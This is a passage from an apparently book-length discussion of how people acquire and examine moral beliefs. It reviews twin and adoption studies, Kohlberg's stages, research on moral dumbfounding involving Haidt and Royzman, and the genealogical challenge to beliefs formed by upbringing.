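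The researchers measured resemblance with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means a parent's score doesn't help predict the child's, and 1 means it predicts the child's score perfectly. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the correlations between parents and children ranged from −.01 to .24. For benevolence, the correlation was .20 between mothers and daughters and −.01 between fathers and sons. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can account for, so mothers' benevolence scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in their daughters' scores.

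Political loyalties run in families much more strongly. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, put the usual correlation between American parents' party identification and their children's at .3 to .6. People who choose a party usually take sides on moral questions, such as how to punish criminals and what the rich owe the poor, though party loyalty is not itself a moral belief.

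Ojeda and Hatemi argue that even this resemblance exaggerates how much parents pass on. They imagine Republican parents with two Republican children. The daughter knows her parents are Republicans and wants to be like them. The son thinks they are Democrats and chose the Republican Party to be different. Both children share their parents' party, but only the daughter got it from them.

Agreement between parents and children can overstate how many children knowingly adopted their parents' party. In an invented example, 100 children have Republican parents. Seventy of them know it, and 45 of those 70 become Republicans. The other 30 are wrong about their parents' party, but 10 of them become Republicans anyway. Parent and child then agree in 55 families, but only 45 of the children knowingly adopted their parents' party.

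Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, tested whether children adopt their parents' political party, using 4,852 parent-child pairs from three American studies. Fewer than half of the children both knew their parents' party and adopted it. Children who were close to their parents, or whose parents had strong views, were more likely to want to be like them but no better at recognising what they believed. Children from more political homes were better at recognising their parents' beliefs but no keener to share them. More educated children were at least as good at identifying their parents' party but seemed more likely to reject it.

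This test probably works better for party affiliation than for morality. A child has to know that his parents are Republicans before he can follow them into the party. But a child whose parents made her return a borrowed bicycle on time may learn to keep her word without ever forming an opinion about what her parents believe. Aristotle and Oakeshott thought most moral learning was like this, and a researcher who asked children to describe their parents' values would miss much of it. Parents also influence a child who joins the opposing party to annoy them, although he hasn't inherited their politics.

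### How twin studies work

Children who resemble their parents may have learned from them, but they also inherited their genes. Twin studies try to separate these explanations by comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people.

Let r<sub>MZ</sub> be the correlation between identical twins and r<sub>DZ</sub> the correlation between fraternal twins. Researchers divide the differences between people into three parts:

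- h² is heritability, the share associated with genetic differences.
- c² is the share due to the shared environment, meaning influences that make children raised in the same home alike, apart from their genes.
- e² is everything else, including separate friends, separate experiences and errors of measurement.

Identical twins resemble each other because of all their genes and their shared environment, and fraternal twins because of half as much genetic similarity and the same shared environment. That gives two equations:

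r<sub>MZ</sub> = h² + c²

r<sub>DZ</sub> = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves ½h², so:

h² = 2(r<sub>MZ</sub> − r<sub>DZ</sub>)

c² = 2r<sub>DZ</sub> − r<sub>MZ</sub>

e² = 1 − r<sub>MZ</sub>

Suppose researchers ask twins to rate from 1 to 10 how wrong it is to keep chickens in crowded sheds, and the correlation between twins' ratings is .50 for identical pairs and .35 for fraternal pairs. Heritability is then 2 × (.50 − .35) = .30, the shared environment accounts for (2 × .35) − .50 = .20, and everything else accounts for the remaining .50.

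Heritability describes the differences between people in one population at one time, so a figure of 30% does not mean that 30% of Ruth's belief came from her genes. If half the families in Ruth's country became Jains and taught their children accordingly, homes would differ much more. The shared environment would then account for more of the differences in belief, and heritability would fall even though nobody's genes had changed. Genetic influence is also not the kind of inheritance that matters to traditionalists, who are concerned with what people learn from their parents and society.

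The formulas also rest on assumptions that may be false. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the formulas count some of the effect of that treatment as genetic. If people marry partners who resemble them, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas count some of that genetic similarity as an effect of the home. This second problem affects several values. In the German families, mothers' and fathers' scores had a correlation of .28 for the love of excitement and .24 for security.

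The formulas sometimes give impossible results. For benevolence, the German study found a correlation of .45 between identical twins and .12 between same-sex fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of .66 and a negative value, −.21, for shared environment. Chance may partly explain this. Some genes may also work only in combination, which would make identical twins, who share every combination, more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. Kandler and colleagues included parents in their study partly to deal with such problems.

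### What twin studies have found

Averaged over the eight values, the differences between the German children broke down as follows:

| Source of the differences | Share | Share after correcting for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 26% | 37% |
| Parents' influence apart from genes | 1% | 1% |
| Overlap between parents' genes and the home they provide | 1% | 2% |
| Other influences the twins share | 7% | 10% |
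| Influences the twins do not share | 65% | 50% |

The overlap in the third row arises when, for example, parents who dislike change pass on genes that make a child cautious and also choose to live among traditional people. The averages also combine very different results for different values. Before correction, genes accounted for 40% of the differences in benevolence and none of the differences in security, and parents' influence apart from genes never accounted for more than 4%.

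The second row of the table can miss some of parents' influence because parents don't always teach what they value. An ambitious father may want his children to be modest, and comparing his ambition with theirs would not reveal what he taught them. But if such teaching made twins alike, it should increase the figure in the fourth row, which is also small. Parents could still have a large influence that affects each child differently. For example, one twin may adopt her mother's charity while the other is put off by hearing about it. Twin studies count this as an influence the twins do not share, along with their separate friends and experiences at school.

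The children were also very young, and the study was too small to measure each value precisely, but its general pattern is common. *Beyond Culture and the Family*, a 2020 review of twin studies of values by Twito and Knafo-Noam, found that genes and experiences that twins do not share usually matter, while the shared environment explains much less.

Genes also seem to affect how people respond to the principles that philosophers argue about. As Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, the psychologist Timothy Bates gave a questionnaire on utilitarianism to 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins. It measured two attitudes. Impartial beneficence is a willingness to promote everyone's welfare without favouring anyone, much as Sidgwick recommended. Instrumental harm is a willingness to hurt some people for a greater good, as in pushing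 the stranger off the footbridge. Heritability was 58% for impartial beneficence, 42% for instrumental harm and 52% for utilitarian leanings overall, and growing up in the same home made little difference. Largely different genes influenced the two attitudes, so people genetically inclined towards impartial beneficence are not especially inclined to accept instrumental harm.

Genes presumably don't determine directly which moral theory a person accepts, but they may affect how strongly she feels other people's suffering, which may make one principle seem more evident to her than another. If so, two people who reason equally well could start from different principles because of their genes. Reasoning for oneself removes some of the influence of upbringing, but a person's premises still have causes outside her reasoning.

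The home matters more for some attitudes than for others. Petrova (2026), in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, describes a study of 1,440 German families by Christian Kandler, Jana Instinske and Edward Bell. They compared authoritarianism, which includes a preference for obedience and convention, with a preference for some groups to dominate others. Genes accounted for about the same share of the differences between people in both. But people who valued obedience tended to marry each other, pass on the relevant genes and run homes that rewarded obedience, whereas the home had little effect on the preference for dominance. This may be because parents give children orders every day but seldom discuss which group should rule. If so, parents who insist on inherited rules are the most likely to pass on respect for them.

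The surroundings that twins shared had almost no effect at 15 but a noticeable one at 21 and 27, although the researchers had expected the effect to fade as the twins grew up. They suspect that twins discuss politics more once they can vote. But they compared different people at each age, and many of the differences between the age groups were not statistically significant.

### The dispute over moral foundations

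The results of a twin study also depend on how well its questions measure morality, as a dispute over Haidt's moral foundations theory illustrates. The theory holds that people's moral judgements grow out of at least five innate concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and sanctity. It predicts that differences in how much each concern matters to people are partly heritable. In 2016 the political scientist Kevin Smith and four colleagues reported that a test on Australian twins had found little evidence of this, and that people's scores changed considerably over about two years.

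Haidt replied that the study had hardly measured the foundations, and compared it to judging whether a mountain has moved by asking his eight-year-old son to draw it twice. The first round, in about 2008, used only ten questions, two for each foundation, and three were among the worst he and his colleagues had ever tried. He checked the ten questions on 28,596 people who had answered a longer questionnaire. Reliability, or how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing, averaged .53 for the two-question scales and .74 for the full ones.

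Random measurement error can make heritability look much lower than it is. Suppose the true correlations are .50 for identical twins and .25 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of .50 under the twin formulas. Random error shrinks both correlations in proportion to reliability, so with a reliability of .53 the researchers would see correlations of about .27 and .13. They would estimate heritability at about .27 and attribute most of the remaining differences to separate experiences, although much of that variation would be noise. In a small sample, they might not be able to tell .27 from zero.

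Haidt helped create the theory and had an obvious interest in defending it, but his criticism of the first round is convincing. It is weaker against the second round, which used a 20-question version that he and his colleagues somewhat reluctantly accept. Haidt says the data support no conclusions about stability and few about heritability.

Later results favour him. In the first of two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total, Zakharin and Bates (2022) found significant heritability for two broad groups of concerns, one about protecting individuals and the other about holding groups together. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) reports consistent evidence of heritability when researchers use moral dilemmas instead of the foundations questionnaire. Moral concerns are therefore probably heritable to some degree. Whether there are five foundations is less clear, because Zakharin and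 Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that existing models of the questionnaire fit people's answers poorly.

### Adopted children

Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more directly. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* explains in its review of research designs that adoptive parents provide a home but no genes, while biological parents who have no contact with the child provide only genes. Shared genes therefore can't explain any resemblance between adopted children and the parents who raised them.

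In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families*, Willoughby and colleagues compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. They measured seven political attitudes and found that both parents had influenced most of them, through genes and by other means. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while the home environment had its largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism. The children had left home long before, so the influence of the home was more than teenagers agreeing with their parents to avoid conflict.

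*Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting* found that adoptees in Sweden were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home mattered more for adoptees whose biological mothers did not vote. Many people regard voting as a civic duty, and these results suggest that families can pass on the habit of voting whether or not they pass on a belief about why people should vote.

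These findings seem to conflict with the tiny parental influence on the German children's values, but the difference may be due to what the researchers measured. Parents can tell a child which side they are on in an argument about taxes, but they will find it harder to teach her exactly how much to value achievement compared with pleasure. The results for parties fit this explanation. *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005) found that genes were important for political attitudes and ideology but less so for party identification, the trait on which parents and children are most alike. Parents may therefore influence a child's stated positions more than her temperament, and moral rules such as "don't eat meat" look more like stated positions.

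Adoption studies may underestimate parents' influence. Agencies screen adoptive parents and tend to reject cruel or chaotic homes, so the homes in these studies vary less than homes in general.

### Norms that everyone shares

Twin and adoption studies explain why people in one population differ from each other. If every child in a country learned at home that eating dogs is wrong, there would be no differences to explain, so researchers would find no effect of the home on this belief.

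In the German data, children rated benevolence about 4.8 and power about 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. Their mothers' averages were 4.6 and 2.4, and their fathers' were 4.5 and 3.0. Kandler and colleagues suggest that parents generally teach children to value helping others above dominating them, because societies work better that way. Such teaching could be very successful and still not show up in the correlations. But most people might rank the two values in this order whatever their parents did, and a study of one country cannot show which explanation is right.

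Comparing societies can reveal differences that twin studies within one society miss. For example, researchers might ask people in Ruth's town and a Jain town to rate killing a chicken for food from 1 to 10, where 10 means very wrong. The average might be 4 in Ruth's town and 9 in the Jain town, each with a standard deviation of 1. Twin studies within each town might find that the shared environment accounts for none of the differences among its residents. Yet if the researchers combined equal numbers of people from both towns, the variance within towns would be 1 and the variance between them would be 2.5² = 6.25. The difference between towns would then account for 6.25 ÷ 7.25, or about 86%, of the total variance.

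Real differences can be nearly as large. When Pew asked people in 34 countries in 2019 whether society should accept homosexuality, 94% of Swedes said yes and 7% of Nigerians did. By the same calculation, in a sample with equal numbers from each country, the difference between the countries accounts for about three quarters of the variation. Sweden and Nigeria were at the extremes, so the share would be smaller for most pairs of countries. It is smaller still for abstract values. People almost everywhere value kindness, for example, even though they disagree a great deal about whom it requires them to accept. In 2011 Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz found that most value priorities vary far more within countries than between them, though conformity was something of an exception.

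Swedes and Nigerians differ in wealth, law, religion and, to some extent, genes, so a gap between their moral views doesn't by itself prove that they learned those views from the people around them. Migrants' descendants provide a better test, because they share many of their ancestors' genes but grow up in a different society. The economists Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli followed the attitudes of successive generations of European immigrants to the United States. The descendants moved fairly quickly towards other Americans' views on subjects such as cooperation, redistribution and premarital sex. Their deep religious values, political orientation and some of their family and moral values changed much more slowly.

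The quick changes are good evidence that the surrounding society matters, since the immigrants' genes could not have changed much in two or three generations. The slow ones are harder to interpret. Families and churches may have preserved the old views, but genes might also have contributed, and people who marry within their own community pass on both. Migrants also differ from the people they leave behind. Someone who leaves a village because she dislikes its morality may raise children who would have disagreed with the village even if the family had stayed.

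A difference in values between parents and children doesn't necessarily mean that a society's values are changing. The German children valued fun and excitement more than their parents did, while the parents cared more about security and making their own decisions. But the children would probably come to value security more as they got older. A survey taken in a single year can't distinguish the effect of growing older from the effect of having grown up at a different time.

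Repeated surveys of one country can show how moral beliefs change over a few generations. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and in 2021 it found that 94% did. Genes cannot explain a change that fast. Parents passing on their own beliefs cannot explain it either, because most of the Americans who approved in 2021 had parents or grandparents who grew up when nearly everyone disapproved.

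Some of this change came from younger people replacing older ones, but adults also change their minds. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought society should accept homosexuality rose from 49% in 2007 to 72% in 2019. People who reached adulthood between those years made up roughly a fifth of adults in 2019. Even if all of them held this view, about 65% of older adults must have held it too. Deaths among the oldest explain part of the rise from 49% to 65%, but millions of people must have given up a view they had held as adults, whether because they examined it or because the people around them were giving it up too.

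## How far people examine the morality they absorb

Opinion polls record what people believe but seldom how they came to believe it. Psychologists have tried to find out more by asking people to judge a moral problem and then defend their judgement.

### Kohlberg's stages

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing people in this way in the 1950s. Snarey and Samuelson (2021) write that he saw children, adolescents and adults alike as "developing moral philosophers" who form their own judgements and can revise them. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz has a dying wife and must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop to steal a drug that may save her. Kohlberg cared less about whether people thought Heinz should steal it than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages:

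| Stage | What settles the question | A reason someone might give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | He shouldn't steal it, because he would go to prison |
| 2 | Self-interest | He should steal it if he wants his wife back |
| 3 | Other people's approval | He should, because a good husband would |
| 4 | Law and social order | He shouldn't, because nobody would be safe if desperate people ignored the law |
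| 5 | Rights and the purpose of laws | He should, because property laws exist to benefit people, and her life matters more |
| 6 | Universal principles | He should, because people who didn't know whether they would be Heinz, his wife or the druggist would agree to put her life first |

Kohlberg called Stages 3 and 4 conventional because people at those stages reason from what their family or society expects. People at Stages 5 and 6, which he called principled, judge those expectations by another standard.

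Kohlberg and his colleagues followed 58 American boys for twenty years and interviewed them every three or four years. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook chart of the results, shows that reasoning at Stages 1 and 2 fell sharply in early adolescence and that Stage 4 reasoning rose steadily into adulthood. Stage 5 reasoning was still uncommon at 24. Only about one in eight of the men ever reached the principled level, and all who did had finished college. Stage 6 was so rare that Kohlberg's team stopped scoring it.

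In 1985 Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. People nearly everywhere went through Kohlberg's early stages in the same order. *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, notes that they did so at different rates. Principled reasoning was rare in every country. Some people in most of the urban, middle-class samples used it, but nobody in the traditional villages did.

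Villagers may have less occasion to question their customs, but Snarey suspected that the scoring was also partly to blame. He had interviewed members of Israeli kibbutzim who gave thoughtful defenses of equality and solidarity, and their answers didn't fit Kohlberg's manual well because it defined principled reasoning largely in terms of individual rights. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys and undervalued care for particular people, which she thought was more typical of women. Later reviews found little difference between the scores of men and women with similar education, so the scale probably isn't biased against women in the way she feared, though it could still undervalue care in both sexes.

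A more basic problem is that the stages classify people by the kind of reason they give, not by whether they have weighed it. A woman at Stage 4 may have read widely about revolutions and concluded that breaking the law usually does more harm than good, while a man at Stage 5 may be repeating what his professors said about human rights. The interview also favours articulate people. When James Rest, who worked in Kohlberg's tradition, asked people to rank written reasons rather than produce their own, he found more principled thinking. We therefore can't conclude from Kohlberg's figures that seven people in eight never examine their morality.

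### Intuitions first and reasons afterwards

Haidt doubts that the reasons people give in such interviews produced their judgements at all. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, proposed what he called the social intuitionist model, which works roughly like this:

1. A person sees or hears about an act and has a moral intuition about it, often with a flash of feeling.
2. She judges the act right or wrong on the strength of that intuition.
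3. If somebody asks her why, she looks for reasons that support the judgement she has already made.
4. Her reasons, or simply the fact that she disapproves, affect other people's intuitions, and theirs affect hers.

Haidt compares a person reasoning about a moral judgement to a lawyer building a case, whereas Kohlberg pictured a judge looking for the truth. Haidt thinks people sometimes reason their way to a judgement but rarely do so alone, and that they are more likely to change their minds because of what friends say or feel. If he is right, family and peers give people their first intuitions and keep adjusting them for life. Haidt is describing how people judge, not how they should, and he notes that following intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy.

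Haidt's most famous evidence comes from interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy held with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, a 2015 article, describes the design. The students heard three stories. One was about Heinz and another was about cannibalism. In the third, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The students were also invited to drink juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls. Haidt expected them to reason about Heinz but to react to everything else by intuition.

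An interviewer rebutted whatever reasons the students gave for condemning Julie and Mark. If a student mentioned birth defects, for instance, he pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. The share of students who said the siblings' behavior was acceptable rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Many of the rest laughed or stuttered and said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

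### Whether dumbfounded people lack reasons

The interviewer kept insisting that no harm was done, but the students may not have believed him. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. They found it quite believable that the pair would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nothing bad would follow for them or those close to them (20).

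Royzman and colleagues then ran interviews like Haidt's with 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. None of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria, they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm would occur.

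In a third study, 53 students answered separate surveys weeks apart. Only 14 both accepted that the siblings, Julie and Mark, came to no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had condemned the siblings, compared with 32 of the other 39. After the researchers interviewed the four, only one (1 of the 53 students) still condemned the siblings without being able to reconcile this with his other answers.

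The comparison between 4 in 14 and 32 in 39 suggests that people's judgements do follow their reasons. Haidt would answer that the influence may run the other way, as he had already argued about abortion. People who think life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, but they may have adopted that belief because abortion already felt wrong to them. In the same way, students may expect the siblings to suffer because they already condemn them.

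In 2020 McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, added that agreeing with a reason is different from judging because of it. They imagine a man who doesn't want to go swimming because changing and drying off is too much effort. His friend remarks that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and he says "Yeah exactly!" He has endorsed a reason that played no part in his decision. So McHugh and colleagues put the story of Julie and Mark to 502 people online and counted as dumbfounded those who chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The result depended on whom they excluded for having a reason after all:

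| People included | Number | Dumbfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Those who endorsed neither a principle about harm nor one about breaking norms | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Those who did not both endorse such a principle and mention it in their own words | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| The same, but excluding people over harm only if they also objected to risky activities such as boxing | 345 | 69 (20%) |

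The second row follows Royzman's rule, and its nine people are about 2% of the whole sample, almost exactly what Royzman found. But that rule also excluded 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did. These people had endorsed a principle that seemed to rule out the act and then did not condemn it, which is good evidence that people don't always judge by the principles they endorse. The last row goes too far in the other direction. Someone can believe that a risk of harm counts against an act and still accept boxing because something else outweighs the risk, as Ross thought one duty can outweigh another.

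Dumbfounding looks real but much less common than the original interviews suggested. When McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated those interviews in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, the students admitted to having no reasons in 17% of cases. Dumbfounding also occurs outside the West. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave people in China and India four stories, and about half of each group were dumbfounded at least once. Indians were dumbfounded more often about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley (26%) than about incest (18%), so taboos are not the only cause. The researchers suggest that people become dumbfounded about acts they have learned to treat as wrong by repetition, without anyone discussing why, which fairly describes much inherited morality.

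Researchers can test whether reasons cause judgements by getting only some people to think about reasons. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defense of Julie and Mark's incest. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which contraception had ruled out. It persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had to wait two minutes before answering. In three experiments with a total of 917 participants, described in PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, researchers told some people to think about their reasons and others to rely on their intuitions. Those who thought about their reasons were more inclined to oppose harmful actions and to support actions that prevented harm.

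*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, treats this as a problem for the view, associated with Greene, that reflection leads people away from ordinary moral rules and towards whatever has the best results. People who think about an inherited rule may well find that they agree with it.

### What children do with the rules they are taught

Parents and teachers forbid many things, from hitting to eating with one's fingers. Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, asked whether children see any difference between these rules. He and his colleagues described a violation to a child and asked whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually said that it would be fine to call a teacher by her first name if the school permitted it, but that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, because it hurts.

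Larry Nucci asked Amish and Mennonite children, who grow up in some of the most traditional communities in America, whether certain acts would still be wrong if God had made no rule about them. Nearly all said that working on Sunday would be all right, but more than 80% said that hitting would still be wrong. The children had learned both rules from the same adults, yet most thought that only one depended on authority.

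In 2007 the philosophers Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich, with three colleagues, objected that Turiel's school examples were too mild. They asked adults about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Only about one in ten thought this acceptable on a modern ship, but about half did if it happened three hundred years ago, when whipping was legal and common. So people sometimes treat even serious harm as a matter of local rules. Turiel's defenders reply that people may have thought whipping was less unjust then, not just more customary, because they assumed that sailors accepted it or that a ship could not run without it. But a 2015 study of seven societies by Daniel Fessler and colleagues also found that people judged harmful acts less wrong if they happened long ago or far away, or if a respected leader approved.

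Upbringing also influences which acts people judge in moral terms. In 1993, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Royzman and colleagues report that well-off Philadelphians mostly did not consider these acts morally wrong, while poorer people, especially in Brazil, did.

Children might have learned Turiel's distinction from their parents. A mother whose son hits his sister tends to say "Look, you've hurt her", whereas if he eats with his fingers she tells him that we don't do that here. Turiel's evidence shows that children attend to the reasons adults give as well as to the prohibitions, but not that they would have reached the distinction without help.

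### Working out how far a rule extends

Adults seldom explain exactly what a rule covers, so children have to infer it from examples. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that people do this much as a good statistician would. Suppose a girl sees three children scolded for putting muddy boots on a carpet. The rule might be narrow, forbidding children to put boots there, or it might be broad, also forbidding them to leave boots that someone else has put there. If the rule were broad, and half of all violations involved leaving boots, the chance that three random examples would all involve putting them there is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If the rule is narrow, the chance is 1. If she thought both rules equally likely at first, the probability that the rule is narrow is now:

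1 ÷ (1 + ⅛) = 8/9, or about 89%

In experiments, adults learned unfamiliar rules from examples of violations. Those who saw only examples of people acting usually inferred a narrow rule that covered only actions. Those who also saw examples of people letting a situation continue inferred a broader rule that covered allowing as well. Nichols and colleagues found that in recorded conversations between parents and young children, nearly all corrections concerned things the child had done. A child corrected this way could reasonably conclude that morality is mostly about what people do, and much less about what they allow.

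This offers another explanation of why people object more to pushing a man off a footbridge than to letting five people die. Singer attributed the difference to an emotional reaction inherited from our ancestors, but it could partly come from a sensible inference people made as children about which rules adults enforce. That inference can't establish that the rules are right, though. Parents rarely scold a toddler for failing to help starving children abroad, so even a child who learns perfectly from their examples won't learn whether adults ought to help.

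Children also have to work out whom a rule applies to. In 2023 Scott Partington, Nichols and Tamar Kushnir showed 480 adults and 120 children violations of a new rule, drawn from one of two unfamiliar groups. Adults and children aged seven and eight used the pattern of examples to judge whether the rule applied to one group or both. Children aged five and six tended to assume it applied to everybody, whatever the examples. A young child who thinks her family's rules hold everywhere may not yet have learned to infer that a rule applies only to some people.

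### Whether training makes judgement steadier

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of moral cases swayed professional philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's, even though philosophers examine moral beliefs for a living and ought to be harder to sway with irrelevant details. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of cases in different orders to more than 300 philosophers and a larger number of other people. One pair was the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley case. People who read the footbridge case first judged the switch more harshly than people who read the switch case first.

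The order of the cases also affected whether philosophers afterwards endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Some had apparently chosen a principle to fit the judgements they had just made, which is consistent with Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client.

The order effect persisted in their 2015 study even when participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think of other versions of the case. It also persisted among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann got slightly more encouraging results in 2022, when they tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases but had a small advantage in certain cases.

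Trolley cases are designed to be difficult, and most people have never had to form a view about the footbridge case. A philosopher whose answer depends on which case she considered first may still have stable views about keeping promises. But people most need reasoning in hard cases, and she would have no way of noticing that the order had affected her answer. *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, a 2024 paper on moral progress, points out that people who begin with the footbridge case are less likely to give inconsistent answers, and so less likely to doubt and revise them. They may feel surer of their view because they never faced the conflict that would have made them reconsider it.

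Teaching people to be impartial has had mixed results too. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) reports five experiments on the tendency to think better of someone's character when their unfair act benefits oneself. A lesson encouraging impartiality reduced this bias in the first experiment but not when the researchers tested it again in the fifth. Telling people they would have to account for their judgements made no consistent difference.

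### What it means to leave a belief unexamined

A belief is examined if its holder has tested the grounds for it and could state them. People can fall short of this in different ways. Royzman's students had grounds for condemning Julie and Mark but stopped stating them when an interviewer objected. The Amish child who says hitting hurts can state a ground, and she applies it even when an authority disagrees, but she has probably never considered a serious objection to it. The philosophers could state their grounds and had considered many objections, but the order in which they read two stories still swayed their judgments.

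A quick judgement may rest on earlier reasoning. The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued in a 2003 reply to Haidt that people can shape their later intuitions this way. A woman who thought through the case for revenge at thirty and rejected it will probably reject it at forty without thinking, and she may have forgotten half her arguments. An interviewer who met her then might think she had simply absorbed the belief from her parents.

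How people respond when their reasons turn out not to support their belief reveals more. Royzman and colleagues called back four students, two of whom had condemned Julie and Mark even though they accepted that the siblings came to no harm and agreed that harmless acts of this kind are not wrong. An interviewer showed each of these two students her answers. One decided that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, and the other decided that an act can be wrong without harming anyone.

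## Whether an origin in upbringing undermines a moral belief

When a person runs out of reasons for a moral belief, others may say she holds it only because of how her parents brought her up. People also raise this genealogical challenge against beliefs supported by good arguments.

Mill gave a version of this argument in *On Liberty*. He wrote that people who distrust their own judgement often rely on that of "the world", by which they mean their own party, church or social class, and aren't troubled that "mere accident" decided which world this was. Mill thought that a man who belongs to the Church of England because he grew up in London would have become a Buddhist or a Confucian if he had grown up in Peking. Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, extends the point from religion to morals. Someone who eats meat in London might have refused it in a Jain family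 in India, and someone who condemns slavery today might have defended it in ancient Rome.

Mill wanted the churchman to let other people argue against his religion, but did not conclude that he should give it up. Mill thought that beliefs which had faced open criticism were safe enough to act on. Many people who raise the challenge today go further and think that learning where a belief came from is itself a reason to hold it less firmly.

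### The argument step by step

Ruth, who stopped buying chickens from crowded sheds, still thinks it is fine to kill a chicken painlessly for food. The challenge to her belief runs as follows:

1. Ruth believes this because of her upbringing.
2. If she had grown up in a Jain family, she would have believed the opposite just as firmly.
3. She has no independent reason to trust her own upbringing over a Jain one. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments that persuaded her of it.
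4. Anyone who has no such reason should lower her confidence in what her upbringing taught her.
5. Therefore Ruth should be less confident that killing the chicken is fine.

The word "because" in the first premise is ambiguous, since it can introduce the cause of a belief or the grounds for it. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) thinks a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. His memory is both the cause of his belief and his grounds for it. Upbringing can work the same way. A boy whose mother says "Look, you've hurt her" believes that hitting is wrong because of his mother, but she has also given him a good reason to believe it.

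The second premise is true of only some moral beliefs. Ruth would probably have learned that hitting people for fun is wrong wherever she grew up, so the challenge barely applies to that belief. Even when the premise is true, it does not undermine a belief by itself. Coliva points out that someone who died before 1969 would have believed that nobody had ever been on the moon, and this gives no one now a reason to doubt the moon landings. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer learned it from those around them and have not seen the medical evidence. Their belief is still reasonable because the researchers they rely on have that evidence.

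### When an upbringing counts as evidence

The idea behind the third and fourth premises is that an upbringing like Ruth's would have produced her belief whether or not it was true. Probability theory can make this precise. Let *p* be how probable the belief is on everything else Ruth knows. Let *t* be the chance that an upbringing like hers would instil the belief if it were true, and *f* the chance that it would do so if the belief were false. Once she takes into account that she grew up to hold it, the probability that it is true is:

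*pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are equal, they cancel out and the answer is just *p*. The fact that she holds the belief then tells her nothing about whether it is true. If *p* is 50%, different upbringings give these results:

| Chance of instilling the belief if true | Chance of instilling it if false | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
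| 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% |

People who raise the challenge have the first row in mind, where parents teach their children to eat whatever the neighbours happen to eat. The second and third rows describe communities that notice some of their mistakes and stop teaching them. The last row might fit beliefs that serve the people who teach them. If slaveholders are more willing to teach their children convenient falsehoods about slavery than inconvenient truths, the children should treat having been taught a belief about slavery as evidence against it.

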